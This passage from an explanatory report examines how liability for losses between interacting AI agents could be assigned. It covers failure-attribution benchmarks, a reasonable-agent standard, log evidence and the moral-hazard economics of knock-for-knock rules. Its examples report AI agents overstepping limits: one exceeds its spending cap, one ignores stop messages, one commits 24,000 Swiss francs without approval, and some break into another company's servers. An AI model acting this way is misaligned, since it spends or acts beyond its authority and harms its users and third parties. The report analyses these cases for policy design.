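The researchers then asked language models to find the same agents and steps. In one method, the model read the whole log at once. In another, it read one step at a time and stopped when it found a mistake. In the third, it repeatedly split the log in half and kept the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the exact step. On logs from the one hand-designed system, the best accuracy for the step was 8.77%.

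Even the reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, weren't accurate enough to be useful in practice. Current models are far more capable, so these results are a poor guide to what software could do now.

Researchers have since developed new methods and tests. *BLADE* (2026) compares a new method with seven others on Who&When Pro, a benchmark of natural failures and errors planted by researchers. The methods run without the correct answer to the original task, which makes the test more like a real dispute. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces another benchmark, with an extra score that also accepts answers that are a few steps off.

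How precise the software must be depends on the convention. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), software can identify the right agent but the wrong step. That might be enough to decide which firm pays, but not to tell which orders came before a stop message and which came after.

The Who&When labels also don't match legal fault well. In the invented case, A's agent placed the excessive orders before B's agent ignored anything, and correcting those orders would have prevented the loss. The decisive mistake was therefore A's under the researchers' definition, but the inquiry put only 25% of the fault on A. Software that predicted every label correctly would still assign the fault to the wrong firm, and it wouldn't give percentages.

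The software would also need the complete log. The systems in Who&When were teams of agents working on a shared task, whereas A and B are separate businesses that each hold part of the evidence. For now, software seems better suited to finding the passages an arbitrator should read than to dividing the loss.

### What counts as reasonable conduct?

Once the arbitrator knows what happened, someone has to judge it. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which asks whether the agent's design included four safeguards:

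- **Confirmation:** The agent describes any high-risk action and gets approval before taking it.
- **Transparency:** It shows its sources and how uncertain it is when someone might rely on its advice.
- **Regular checks:** It verifies during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- **Logging:** The firm that controls the logging system keeps records that would reveal tampering.

Yao proposes that courts examine the step that caused the harm. Courts would ask whether a person set the overall goal, whether a chain of logged steps connected that goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent took a high-risk step without confirmation.

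In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). The sponsorship served his goal, but he had never approved it. Yao argues that the developer or deployer may be liable if the agent had no spending cap and could make such a commitment without asking for confirmation.

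Both firms in the invented case would have trouble meeting this standard. A's agent exceeded its limit, apparently without asking anyone, and B's agent kept accepting orders after a stop message. But the standard wouldn't show that 25% and 75% was the right division. Yao focuses mainly on dividing responsibility between an agent's user and its developer, and expects the evidence to become more complicated when several agents interact. Nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

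Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, offer a method that may suit longer chains better. They treat an AI system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for care. They then map how the system interacted with people, firms and other AI systems, and use the map to divide responsibility among the people and firms. This could help when agents from four firms have produced a faulty report, although the firms could also dispute each proxy.

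Published conduct rules, like those ships follow, are much easier to apply:

| | Reasonable-agent standard | Published conduct rules |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the firm build in suitable safeguards? | Did the agent break a rule? |
| Main evidence | Internal logs, code and permission settings | Messages between the agents |
| Harm that nobody anticipated | The arbitrator can still find fault | There may be no rule to break |
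| Can firms predict the result? | Often not | Usually |

A convention could use both conduct rules and a reasonable-agent standard. The arbitrator would apply the rules first, and turn to the standard only if no rule fitted and the loss was large enough to justify opening the firms' internal records.

### How can firms protect secrets and personal data?

Those records might contain the lowest price that B's agent was allowed to accept, which A would want to know. If A and B were competitors, exchanging that information might also break competition law. Gabison and Xian warn that simply giving an agent access to sensitive information raises trade-secret and privacy concerns. A detailed log creates another copy of that information to protect.

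The firms could disclose evidence in stages, beginning with the messages that both already had. If those didn't settle the dispute, a neutral expert would read the internal records and answer written questions from each side. For example, A's engineers could ask whether B's agent had ever ignored a stop message in testing, without seeing its prices. They might still miss something they would have noticed in the full log, so the arbitrator should be able to show parts of it to outside specialists hired by A, under a confidentiality agreement.

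European data protection law generally prohibits firms from keeping personal data longer than they need it, with some allowance for legal claims. A convention should therefore set a short deadline for claims and let firms delete their logs once it passes. Firms could also replace customers' names with codes and store the key separately.

### What if the records are missing or altered?

Under a rule copied from the 1910 collision treaty, each firm bears its own loss when nobody can establish the cause, so B could gain from losing its logs. Yao proposes that a court could instead assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable to the firm that controlled the logs, or require that firm to disprove the claim against it.

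Courts already presume against a party that fails to produce evidence in some cases. Under the EU's new product liability directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered. US federal courts can presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable only if the party that lost it intended to keep it from the other side. Signatories could agree on a stricter presumption for claims between themselves, but it wouldn't bind a court hearing the haulier's claim.

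The presumption has to be strong, or a firm could still gain by deleting its records. Suppose the full logs would show that B was 75% at fault, so B would bear $675,000 of the $900,000 loss:

| What the arbitrator presumes if B has no logs | B bears | B's gain or loss from deleting them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so each firm bears its own loss | $200,000 | Gains $475,000 |
| B was 50% at fault | $450,000 | Gains $225,000 |
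| B was 75% at fault | $675,000 | No difference |
| B was 100% at fault | $900,000 | Loses $225,000 |

B gains whenever the presumed share is lower than its true share. The arbitrator doesn't know the true share, so the only presumption that always removes this gain is that B was entirely at fault.

That would be harsh on a careful firm whose server had failed. B should therefore be able to rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as A's signed copies of the messages. The convention could also limit the presumption to what the missing records would have shown. If B lost ten minutes of logs, the arbitrator would presume against B only for those ten minutes and judge the rest of the night on the evidence.

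Deliberately altering records deserves a heavier penalty than losing them. For example, a firm that edited its logs could lose all its claims and pay for the inquiry. If both firms had lost their records, the presumptions against them would cancel out and the convention's default for unexplained losses would apply.

The presumption should apply only to the firm that controlled the missing records. A small shop that rents its purchasing agent may never have had access to the model's internal logs, so it shouldn't have to pay just because the developer failed to keep them.

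## When does a convention weaken the incentive to make agents safe?

Under knock-for-knock, firms don't have to investigate who was at fault, but a careless firm can leave others to bear much of the damage it causes. Economists call this moral hazard, which means that people take fewer precautions against a loss when another party will bear it. The term comes from insurance, where a driver with full theft cover may be less careful about locking the car.

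How much a convention weakens the incentive depends on how much of the damage the firm still bears. In the invented case, B lost $200,000, a quarter of the two firms' combined loss of $800,000, so it still had some reason to fix its selling agent. If B had lost only $32,000, or 4% of the total, it would have had much less reason to do so.

### How much should a firm spend on care?

Let x be the amount firm A spends in a year on care, such as testing and monitoring its agents. L_A and L_B are the losses that A and B can each expect to suffer from incidents that year. Both fall as x rises, though each extra dollar reduces them by less than the one before. This setup leaves out outsiders' losses for now.

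The two firms' combined cost is lowest when A chooses the safety spending x that minimises x + L_A + L_B, where L_A and L_B are A's and B's losses. A should therefore keep spending until the last dollar reduces L_A + L_B by one dollar. But under knock-for-knock A never pays for B's losses, so it minimises x + L_A. It stops when the last dollar reduces its own losses by one dollar, even if the next dollar would have saved B several dollars.

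The own-loss share, s, measures this gap. It is the fraction of the preventable harm that would otherwise fall on A:

s = (fall in L_A from one more dollar of care) / (fall in L_A + L_B from the same dollar)

If developer A pays a share s of the total harm, it stops spending on safety when the last dollar prevents $1/s of harm. That is $4 when s is 0.25 and $25 when s is 0.04.

A firm's own-loss share depends on the harm it could prevent, which may be quite different from the harm it suffers. A firm could lose millions through other firms' mistakes and still have an own-loss share near zero if its own mistakes hurt only other people.

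Suppose a firm spends x on safety and the total expected harm is 100/x, both in millions of dollars a year. The total cost is x + 100/x, which is lowest when x is 10. A firm that bears a share s of the harm instead minimises x + 100s/x, so it spends 10√s.

| Own-loss share | Firm spends on care | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
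| 0.04 | 2 | 50 | 52 |

A firm that bears half of the preventable harm does almost as well at making its agents safe as one that bears all of it. The damage grows quickly only when the firm's share becomes small.

Suppose a fault system would make the firm spend the ideal 10, but arbitrators, lawyers and log analysis cost another 6 a year. The total is 26. Knock-for-knock is slightly cheaper if s is 0.25 and twice as expensive if s is 0.04. The two systems cost the same when 10√s + 10/√s = 26, which happens when s is about 0.22. If the fault system cost only 1 a year to run, knock-for-knock would be cheaper only if s were above about 0.53.

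These figures come from an invented curve, and a different curve would move the break-even point. Nobody knows how quickly spending on care reduces the harm done by AI agents. Cheap precautions are also much less sensitive to s than expensive ones. A $10,000 patch that prevents $1 million of expected harm pays for itself if the firm bears more than 1% of that harm. A low share is more likely to discourage an expensive precaution, such as delaying a release by three months.

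### Can both firms have a full reason to be careful?

In most incidents, both firms could have done something to prevent the harm. *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (Brown, 1973) gave the first formal proof that certain liability rules can lead both sides to take the right amount of care. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) illustrates this with an accident that would cost the victim 100, where care costs the injurer 3 and the victim 2.

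| Who takes care | Chance of an accident | Expected loss | Total cost, including care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Only the victim | 12% | 12 | 14 |
| Only the injurer | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| Both | 6% | 6 | 11 |

If the injurer never pays, only the victim takes care, and the total cost is 14. A knock-for-knock agreement has this effect when the whole loss falls on one side. If the injurer always pays in full, the victim has no reason to be careful, and the total cost is 13.

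With the same numbers, an equal split can be worse than putting the whole loss on either side. If neither side takes care, each expects to bear 7.5. An injurer who took care alone would spend 3 and bear half of 10, or 8 in total. A victim who took care alone would spend 2 and bear half of 12, which is also 8. So neither takes care, and the total cost is 15. Even if both sides began by taking care, either could stop without being worse off.

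*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies the same problem among people who share the results of joint work. Each person has the full incentive to work hard only if they keep all of any extra output, but their shares can't add up to more than one. Likewise, a rule gives both A and B the full incentive to prevent losses only if it charges each of them a dollar for every extra dollar lost, or two dollars in all. If they divide the loss instead, at least one of them pays less than the full dollar.

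Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, first sets out this argument in a few lines of algebra that cover only rules under which shares change smoothly with the result, then gives a proof that also covers sudden jumps. The argument has some exceptions when people dislike risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, finds that a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone except one member when the result is bad, can sometimes produce the ideal effort, though a group of companies seems unlikely to sign one.

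Holmstrom's difficulty arises when payments depend only on the result. A negligence rule avoids it by making payments also depend on what each side did. Suppose the injurer in Shavell's example pays only if it fails to take care. If the victim is careful, a careless injurer can expect to pay 12, so it spends 3 on care instead. The victim then bears any remaining loss, so it spends 2 to reduce the expected loss from 10 to 6. Both sides take care, and the total cost falls to 11.

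This is the best reply to the claim that no division of losses can make both firms careful. It also suggests that courts worry too much about exact percentages. If A expects B to be careful, A knows that if it is careless, it alone will be at fault and will have to pay for all of B's loss. Whether a court would split the fault between two careless firms 70:30 or 75:25 doesn't affect A's decision. The percentages do matter when A expects B to be careless.

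### What if the arbitrators misjudge the right amount of care?

A negligence rule works this well only if someone can identify how much care each firm should have taken. For example, the arbitrators might wrongly think $4 million a year is enough for the firm whose expected harm is 100/x.

If the firm's own-loss share is 0.25, it already spends $5 million without any fault rule. The rule doesn't change that spending, but running it costs the signatories $6 million a year, which raises the total cost from $25 million to $31 million. If the firm's share is 0.04, even this mistaken standard leads it to double its spending from $2 million to $4 million, and the total cost falls from $52 million to $35 million.

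With these numbers, a standard that is too strict does less damage. If the arbitrators required $15 million of care, either firm would comply, and the total cost would be about $27.7 million.

Firms may also overspend because they can't predict what a court will decide. In another of Shavell's examples, moderate care costs 3 and high care costs 5, and moderate care is better for society. But courts misjudge a firm's level of care by one step in a third of cases, in either direction. With moderate care, a firm expects to pay 6.3 in total, including damages it will sometimes owe by mistake. With high care, it expects to pay 5.45, so it chooses high care. An AI developer in that position might make its agents ask for confirmation far too often, because confirmations are easy to prove later.

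Other precautions are hard to prove. Shavell points out that a court can't easily find out how often a driver looked in the mirror, so a negligence rule gives the driver little reason to look more often. A negligence rule can also discourage research on safer designs, because a company that investigates a danger may create the evidence a court needs to decide that it could have done more. An AI developer might therefore run fewer tests that could reveal a weakness. Knock-for-knock gives a firm some reason to take every kind of precaution, including those nobody else can see, but only in proportion to its own losses.

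The convention should also be compared with the law that the firms would face without it, which is far from a perfect negligence rule. A careless firm may escape liability because the loss was purely financial, or because nobody can prove what its agent did. Suppose a careless firm with an own-loss share of 0.25 has to pay for the other firm's losses only one time in ten. Its effective share is then 0.325, because it bears its own quarter of the harm and expects to pay for a tenth of the rest. Ignoring a correct standard of $10 million would be cheaper for it than complying, and it would spend about $5.7 million on safety. A knock-for-knock convention would lower that to $5 million. The convention would therefore reduce safety spending by about $0.7 million, whereas a comparison with ideal courts would suggest a reduction of $5 million.

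### Do fixed tables encourage the right kind of care?

A table avoids most arguments about what care was reasonable, but it mainly rewards firms for avoiding the situations it lists. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multi Task Principal Agent Analyses*, studied a similar problem with employees. When employees are paid only for the parts of a job that are easy to measure, they tend to neglect the rest.

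A table entry that charges B for ignoring a valid stop message gives B a strong reason to make its agent obey such messages. B has much less reason to make the agent notice an absurd series of orders before anyone sends a stop message, because A would still bear its own losses from those orders. B might even prefer a complicated procedure for sending valid messages, since the entry wouldn't charge B for ignoring an invalid one.

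Liability for skipped checks has the same weakness. A seller would make sure that its agent read the buyer's spending limit, but might not care whether an order within that limit made sense. This matters less if the listed checks prevent most of the harm. In card payments, for example, a chip stops a thief from using an ordinary counterfeit card, so a shop that does the required check also prevents that kind of fraud. Nobody yet knows whether any short list of checks would prevent most incidents between AI agents.

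An equal split gives each firm half of the financial incentive, whatever they do. If B's own losses are normally a quarter of the harm it could prevent, moving from knock-for-knock to an equal split doubles its share to 0.5. But if A normally bears the other three quarters, the same move reduces A's incentive to prevent that harm. Larger groups weaken the incentive much further. If 25 signatories shared every loss equally, each would have a share of 0.04 and, in the earlier example, would spend $2 million on care instead of $10 million.

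### Should each firm pay the whole loss?

Holmstrom suggested another solution, which is to let money leave the group so that the members together pay more than the loss. Shavell applied this idea to self-driving cars in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) and in the published version, Shavell (2020).

In his model, two self-driving cars collide and each owner loses $25,000. If neither can sue, each bears their own half of the $50,000 total, as under knock-for-knock. Suppose one owner could spend an extra $1,000 on safety and reduce the expected number of accidents by 0.025. That would prevent $1,250 of expected harm, but only $625 of it would have fallen on that owner. The owner therefore doesn't spend the $1,000, even though doing so would leave the two owners better off in total.

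Making each owner strictly liable to the other doesn't help, because each would receive $25,000 and pay $25,000. Strict liability for the manufacturers fails too, because competition makes them pass the cost on to their customers. The customers still bear only $25,000 of each $50,000 loss, so they don't demand enough safety.

Shavell therefore proposes that each side bear its own loss and also pay the other side's loss to the state. Each owner would then face the full $50,000, so the $1,000 of extra safety would be worth buying. The economist William Vickrey had argued in 1968 that each driver should face the whole cost of an accident, but he didn't work out the legal rules in detail.

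If A and B followed this rule for their own losses, A would bear $600,000 and pay the state $200,000. B would bear $200,000 and pay the state $600,000. Each would be $800,000 worse off, so together they would pay $1.6 million for an $800,000 loss.

Shavell explains why this needn't lead to too much care, even though it looks excessive. Each owner decides alone and faces the true cost of its own decision. If the two owners chose their safety levels together, they would count every dollar of harm twice and spend too much. A convention falls between these cases because its signatories would negotiate the rule together but decide separately how much to spend on their agents.

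The firms would probably never agree to it, since it would cost them twice their losses, so a government would have to impose it. Two firms that have both lost money would then have a strong reason to hide the incident. In Shavell's example, the owners could save $50,000 between them by saying nothing. He thinks the state could prevent owners of self-driving cars from hiding accidents because electronic systems will record the cars' movements. For other kinds of accident, he isn't sure the benefit would be worth the trouble. AI firms keep their own logs, so A and B could cancel the orders and tell nobody.

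Victims also receive no compensation under the rule. Shavell argues that insurance against one's own losses compensates people more cheaply than lawsuits do. That may be true for cars, but the argument is less convincing for AI agents because insurers still know little about the risks.

### Which firms bear too little of the harm?

**Unequal stakes** are probably the most serious problem for knock-for-knock between AI developers. Suppose a firm's agents could cause $9.9 million of damage to a trading partner for every $100,000 they cost the firm itself, so that its own-loss share is 0.01. In the earlier example, a firm with that share would spend $1 million a year on care, and the total cost would be $101 million. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is likely to do most of its damage there, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

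Offshore contractors also have unequal stakes, since a crane costs far less than a platform, but their own crews are on the platform and could be hurt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article about insurance for AI developers, notes that the personal suffering in an accident always gives people some reason to protect themselves, even if insurance covers the financial loss. Moral hazard is therefore usually worse when the harm falls on others. An engineer whose agent wipes another company's database is in no physical danger, so the safety argument for the offshore rule is weaker for AI agents.

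**Losses to outsiders** reduce the share of harm a firm bears only if the firm doesn't have to compensate them. Suppose a quarter of the preventable harm falls on the firm, a quarter on another signatory and half on outsiders. If the outsiders can recover everything from the firm, it bears three quarters of the harm, and the total cost in the earlier example is about $20.2 million. If they can recover nothing, it bears one quarter, and the total cost is $25 million. A convention that leaves outsiders' claims alone doesn't cause this difference. But an outsider such as a haulier with a purely financial loss may already have no claim, and a convention that also removes the firms' claims against each other then leaves very little liability.

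**One-off dealings** remove a penalty that doesn't depend on the law. If A buys from B every week, A can respond to an incident by buying elsewhere, and the risk of losing that profit gives B another reason to be careful. Two agents that find each other through a shared protocol may never deal again, so neither firm has much future business to lose.

Repeated dealing helps only if A can find out that B was careless. Knock-for-knock removes the formal inquiry into fault, but it might make the firms more willing to tell each other what happened. *The false economy of amending knock for knock clauses*, from the Shipowners' Club, argues that weakening these clauses can make it difficult to investigate accidents openly, because the parties start arguing about liability. The club insures shipowners and benefits from clauses that keep liability predictable, but the argument is plausible. A firm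 that will owe nothing has less reason to hide its logs, though it may still hide them to protect its reputation.

**Limited assets** weaken the incentive under almost every rule. Suppose a start-up has $50 million, and its agents have a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss. The expected harm is $5 million, but the start-up can't pay more than it has, so its expected cost is at most $500,000. It wouldn't spend $2 million to remove the danger, even under strict liability. Shavell notes that limited assets mostly discourage precautions against extremely large losses. Switching such a firm from fault to knock-for-knock might reduce its incentive relatively little, because the threat of liability was already weak.

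**A large market share** works in the opposite direction. If a developer's agents make up a fraction m of all agents and meet others at random, then a fraction m of their encounters are with each other. The developer bears all the harm from those encounters. If harm falls equally on both sides, it bears half the harm from the rest. Its own-loss share is therefore

s = m + (1 − m)/2 = (1 + m)/2

A developer with 10% of the market has a share of 0.55, and one with 40% has a share of 0.7. Even a tiny developer has a share of 0.5 under these assumptions, which is enough to bring care close to the best level in the earlier example. Size therefore matters much less than whether the harm falls equally on both sides. The formula also assumes that the developer bears its side's losses, but in many cases its customers would.

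### What if the operator bears the loss?

Suppose a shop rents a purchasing agent from a large developer and signs a convention under which the shop bears its own losses. The developer could have made the agent safer, but under the convention it pays for none of those losses.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this danger in general terms. If several parties can each reduce a risk, a party that faces no liability is likely to invest too little in reducing it. In its example, the person who approves an agent's final step is exposed to liability, but the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not.

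Customers can partly close this gap by refusing to buy unsafe products. In an example from Shavell, a product costs 10 to make, or 12 with proper care. Care reduces the buyer's expected accident losses from 9 to 3. A buyer who understands the risk chooses the safer product, because its full cost is 15 rather than 19. A buyer who can't tell which product is safer compares only the prices, 10 and 12, and chooses the more dangerous one.

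Shavell thinks business customers usually know more about such risks than consumers, because they buy often and in large quantities. A big retailer could perhaps test how often a rented agent ignores stop messages, but a small shop probably couldn't. A new version of the model might also make last month's tests useless.

Even operators who understand the risks perfectly will pay a developer only for safety that protects them. If they bear half of the preventable harm, their demand for safety can give the developer at most half of the full incentive. If they can also detect only a tenth of the difference in safety between two models, the developer's effective share falls to 0.05. In the earlier example, the developer would then spend about $2.2 million on care, and the total cost would be about $47 million.

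Shavell's analysis of product warranties suggests that well-informed buyers will get terms that encourage the right care from both buyer and seller. But buyers who think a risk doesn't exist won't pay for protection against it, so sellers will disclaim liability for that risk. A disclaimer in an AI developer's standard terms is therefore weak evidence that operators were happy to bear the loss.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes to make the party best placed to prevent or control each risk responsible for it. An agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the agent's authority, missing logs and failures to respect a withdrawn permission. The platform that the agent uses would be responsible for careless login security and for refusing valid credentials, so both would have something to lose. The proposal wouldn't fully settle how responsibility is divided between the shop and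 the developer, since either might count as the agent's provider.

Shavell warns that looking for one best-placed party can mislead when both sides should take some care. If either side could completely prevent a loss of 100, and it would cost one side 10 and the other 20, only the first should act. But when the shop should set sensible spending limits and the developer should make an agent that obeys them, a rule that puts the whole loss on one of them removes the other's reason to do its part.

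### Can too many careful agents be a problem?

Care is what a firm does to make each agent safer. The total harm also depends on how many agents the firm runs and how much work it gives them, which economists call the activity level.

In Shavell's example, an activity is worth 40 the first time, another 20 the second and another 9 the third. Each time, proper care costs 3 and the remaining expected harm is 10. The activity is worth doing only twice, because the third time would bring a benefit of 9 at a cost of 13. But under a negligence rule, an injurer who takes proper care doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so the injurer would do it a third time at a cost of only 3.

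A developer that met every safety standard could likewise keep adding agents without paying for the harm they still did to other firms. If half of that harm fell on the developer, the third round would cost it 8 (3 for care and 5 in losses), still less than 9.

That result is the same under knock-for-knock, because each firm bears its own losses whenever nobody is negligent. A good fault system would therefore improve on knock-for-knock by making each agent safer, but it wouldn't reduce the number of agents. Shavell's proposal for payments to the state would affect both, since each firm would face the full 13.

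The number of agents could matter a great deal. In his model of self-driving cars, Shavell assumes that encounters between two owners' cars rise in proportion to the distance each travels. If the same were true of agents, doubling A's agents would double their encounters with B's, and doubling both firms' agents would quadruple those encounters. Each firm's expansion would raise the other's losses, even if no individual agent became more dangerous.

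Courts rarely decide that a careful company has done too much business, and arbitrators would struggle to decide that a careful developer has deployed too many AI agents. They would need to know how valuable each additional agent was and how much harm it was likely to cause.

A convention could also divide losses between firms that were both careful. Dari-Mattiacci, Lovat and Parisi (2014), in *Loss-sharing between Nonnegligent Parties*, study rules of this kind, which give both sides some reason to limit their activity. But the firm that would otherwise have borne the whole loss then has less reason to limit its own activity. *Sharing residual liability* finds that sharing may be the better rule in some cases, including when the two sides are similarly able to avoid the risk.

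This gives some support to an equal split for incidents in which neither firm was at fault, such as the one in which two agents filled a warehouse with unwanted stock. Under an equal split, a firm whose own losses were usually small would pay more as it ran more agents, even if an arbitrator never found anything wrong with them.

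## What has happened to safety where such rules were adopted?

No study has measured how a liability convention affects the safety of AI agents, since no such convention appears to be in force. The closest evidence comes from drivers, offshore contractors, banks and shops. Researchers have studied drivers the most, because some states and provinces reduced what careless drivers pay while others kept the old rules. Most of these studies found more deaths under the new rules, but several found no effect.

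### Did no-fault insurance lead to more road deaths?

A no-fault law requires people injured in road accidents to claim from their own insurers and limits their right to sue the careless driver. Like knock-for-knock, it reduces what that driver has to pay.

No-fault laws only partly reduce drivers' liability. Liao and White (2002), in *No-Fault for Motor Vehicles*, point out that these laws cover injuries but not damage to cars. Most American versions also let victims sue if their losses exceed a threshold, and the families of people killed can normally sue too. So if these laws caused more deaths, it was probably because drivers became a little less careful in general, not because they expected to escape liability for killing someone.

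Elisabeth Landes published the first study in 1982. She compared fatal accidents in US states between 1971 and 1976, using a regression to hold other factors constant. According to Liao and White, she found 4% more fatal accidents in no-fault states where victims could sue only over losses above $500 than in states without no-fault, and 10% more where the threshold was $1,500.

Other researchers have since studied different places and years, using different methods. Liao and White review work by Kochanowski and Young, Zador and Lund, and McEwin. They also review David Loughran's 2001 report for the research organisation RAND, *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents*. Two later American estimates come from Cummins, Phillips and Weiss's *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (2001) and Cohen and Dehejia's *The Effect of Automobile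 Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2003). A Canadian estimate comes from Ghazal's doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Insurance* (2008).

| Study | Place and years | Estimated effect on deaths or fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Landes | US states, 1971–76 | 4% to 10% more |
| Kochanowski and Young | US states, 1975–77 | No significant effect |
| Zador and Lund | US states, 1967–80 | Slightly fewer |
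| McEwin | New Zealand and Australian states, 1970–81 | 16% more |
| Loughran, for RAND | US states, 1967–89 | No significant effect |
| Cummins and colleagues | US states, 1968–94 | 5.5% to 9.9% more |
| Cohen and Dehejia | US states, 1970–98 | About 6% more |
| Ghazal | Seven Canadian provinces | About 5% more |

Most states that adopted no-fault made insurance compulsory at about the same time, so earlier American studies measured the combined effect of the two changes. To separate the two effects, Cohen and Dehejia compared no-fault states with states where insurance was compulsory but victims kept their full right to sue. They also compared each state with itself over time and controlled for changes that affected the whole country in a given year.

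Across the United States, a 6% increase would mean 2,400 to 3,200 more deaths a year. But when Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the few years around each change in the law, the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to having much less data.

The 6% figure also depends heavily on the adjustments. The unadjusted figures show about an eighth fewer deaths per mile driven in no-fault states than elsewhere. That comparison isn't a good guide to the law's effect, because no-fault states differed from the others in many ways, including income and the number of trucks on the road. Still, a reader who distrusts the adjustments has little reason to believe the 6% figure.

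Loughran compared changes in accident rates in the 16 states that adopted no-fault between 1971 and 1976 with changes elsewhere. He found no significant difference in fatal accidents, overall accidents or how often drivers were negligent. The negligence result weakens the case that no-fault increases deaths, because a rise in deaths should come with a rise in careless driving. However, another study in Liao and White's review found more drunk driving in no-fault states.

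### Why do the studies disagree?

Timing is one likely reason. Many states adopted no-fault just before or after the 1973 oil crisis. In 1974 the United States introduced a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, and road deaths fell by about a sixth in one year. If some states slowed down more than others, that difference could easily look like an effect of no-fault in a study of 1971 to 1976. When Zador and Lund re-ran Landes's regressions with eight more years of data, the increase in fatal accidents became a small decrease.

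The laws also differed. New Zealand abolished most lawsuits over injuries, while an American state with a $500 threshold still allowed many of them. Ghazal found similar variation within Canada. Fatal accidents rose by about 6.3% in Quebec and Manitoba, where injured people can't sue at all, and by about 4.1% in Saskatchewan, where they can sue above a financial threshold. They didn't change significantly in Ontario, where the right to sue depends on whether the injury fits a description in the law. These results are roughly what one would expect if liability makes drivers more careful, but four provinces are too few to establish a pattern.

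A higher threshold doesn't necessarily reduce care, however. In Liao and White's model, drivers may take more care when the threshold rises, because making an accident less serious is then more likely to keep the victim below the threshold and unable to sue. Cohen and Dehejia add that drivers without insurance have a reason to be more careful under no-fault, since they can recover less if someone else hits them. The overall effect on care could therefore go either way, even in theory.

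**States also chose their own laws.** If a state adopted no-fault because its roads were getting more dangerous, a later rise in deaths would be weak evidence that the law caused it. Cohen and Dehejia found that a recent jump in deaths didn't make a state significantly more likely to adopt no-fault. When Ghazal used statistical methods designed to correct for this problem, the estimated increase became larger.

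In 1978 Quebec ended lawsuits over road injuries, made insurance compulsory and stopped charging higher premiums to drivers with bad records. Rose Anne Devlin estimated that ending lawsuits raised fatal accidents by 9%. According to Liao and White, Marc Gaudry, who described his model of Quebec's roads in *Measuring the Effects of the 1978 Quebec Automobile Insurance Act*, attributed the rise entirely to the insurance changes. Because all three changes happened together, the data can't easily separate the effect of the liability rule from the effects of the insurance changes.

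If Gaudry was right, the premiums mattered more than the lawsuits. Most drivers have insurance, so a careless driver mainly pays through higher premiums later. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal, reports that Cummins and colleagues suggested raising premiums more for bad drivers as a remedy. A knock-for-knock convention between AI developers could have the same weakness as Quebec's reform if insurers set premiums by each firm's own losses and ignored the harm its agents did to others.

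Cohen and Dehejia also tried to measure the effect of insurance itself. They estimated that each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised deaths by 2%. This result seems less reliable than the one for no-fault because they derived it from states that made insurance compulsory, and those laws had no clear effect on deaths overall. They explain the lack of a clear effect by arguing that newly insured drivers became less careful, while those who remained uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law.

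A rise in deaths of a few percent seems more likely than no rise, because the studies that separate no-fault from other changes tend to find one, but the RAND result is a good reason not to be confident. No-fault also reduced costs, by 21% for a typical American system and 24% for Quebec's, according to estimates in Liao and White's review. Even if no-fault did increase deaths, a similar rule might still be worthwhile for firms whose agents mostly lose each other money.

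### Did knock-for-knock make offshore work more dangerous?

Nobody seems to have measured how such rules have affected safety. Knock-for-knock is so common offshore that researchers have few fault-based contracts to compare it with. Major spills are also very rare, and Cohen, Gottlieb and colleagues (2011) conclude in *Deepwater Drilling* that one can't judge a policy by how it changes their number or size.

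They considered whether an oil company and its contractors might have different reasons to be careful. BP had more to fear from angry motorists, for example, but a drilling contractor might have more workers on the rig. They found no clear evidence in earlier research that such differences caused problems, and gave several reasons why the differences might not matter much. An oil company can supervise a careless contractor, sue it for negligence, hire a different one next time, or do the work itself.

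The threat of a lawsuit doesn't explain Deepwater Horizon well. BP had promised to cover most claims by outsiders against Transocean, so it had little to gain by proving Transocean negligent. The other reasons don't depend on who pays, and would also apply under knock-for-knock.

Transocean also had plenty to lose. Nine of the 11 people killed worked for it, and its rig sank. The court still put 30% of the fault for the blowout on Transocean in 2014, with 67% on BP and 3% on Halliburton. So a firm may be careless even when its own staff and property are at risk. We can't tell from the ruling whether Transocean would have been more careful without BP's promise.

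The commission's report attributed the blowout to "a number of separate risk factors, oversights, and outright mistakes", and found that many of the companies' risky decisions had saved time. Daily hire rates probably encouraged this. Hickox (2014), in *Negative Externalities and Environmental Regulation*, an undergraduate thesis that draws on the commission's report, notes that oil companies traditionally hired drilling vessels by the day, which rewarded finishing quickly. BP was paying roughly $500,000 a day for Deepwater Horizon. The daily rate explains the haste more directly than the indemnity does, although this too is an inference from one disaster.

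BP had also badly underestimated the danger. According to Cohen and colleagues, the risk model that industry and government used put the most likely size of a large spill at 4,600 barrels, but the well released nearly five million. A company that expects a small spill has little reason to pay for precautions against a huge one, even if it would be liable for every barrel. Likewise, a fault rule between AI developers would do little about a danger that none of them took seriously.

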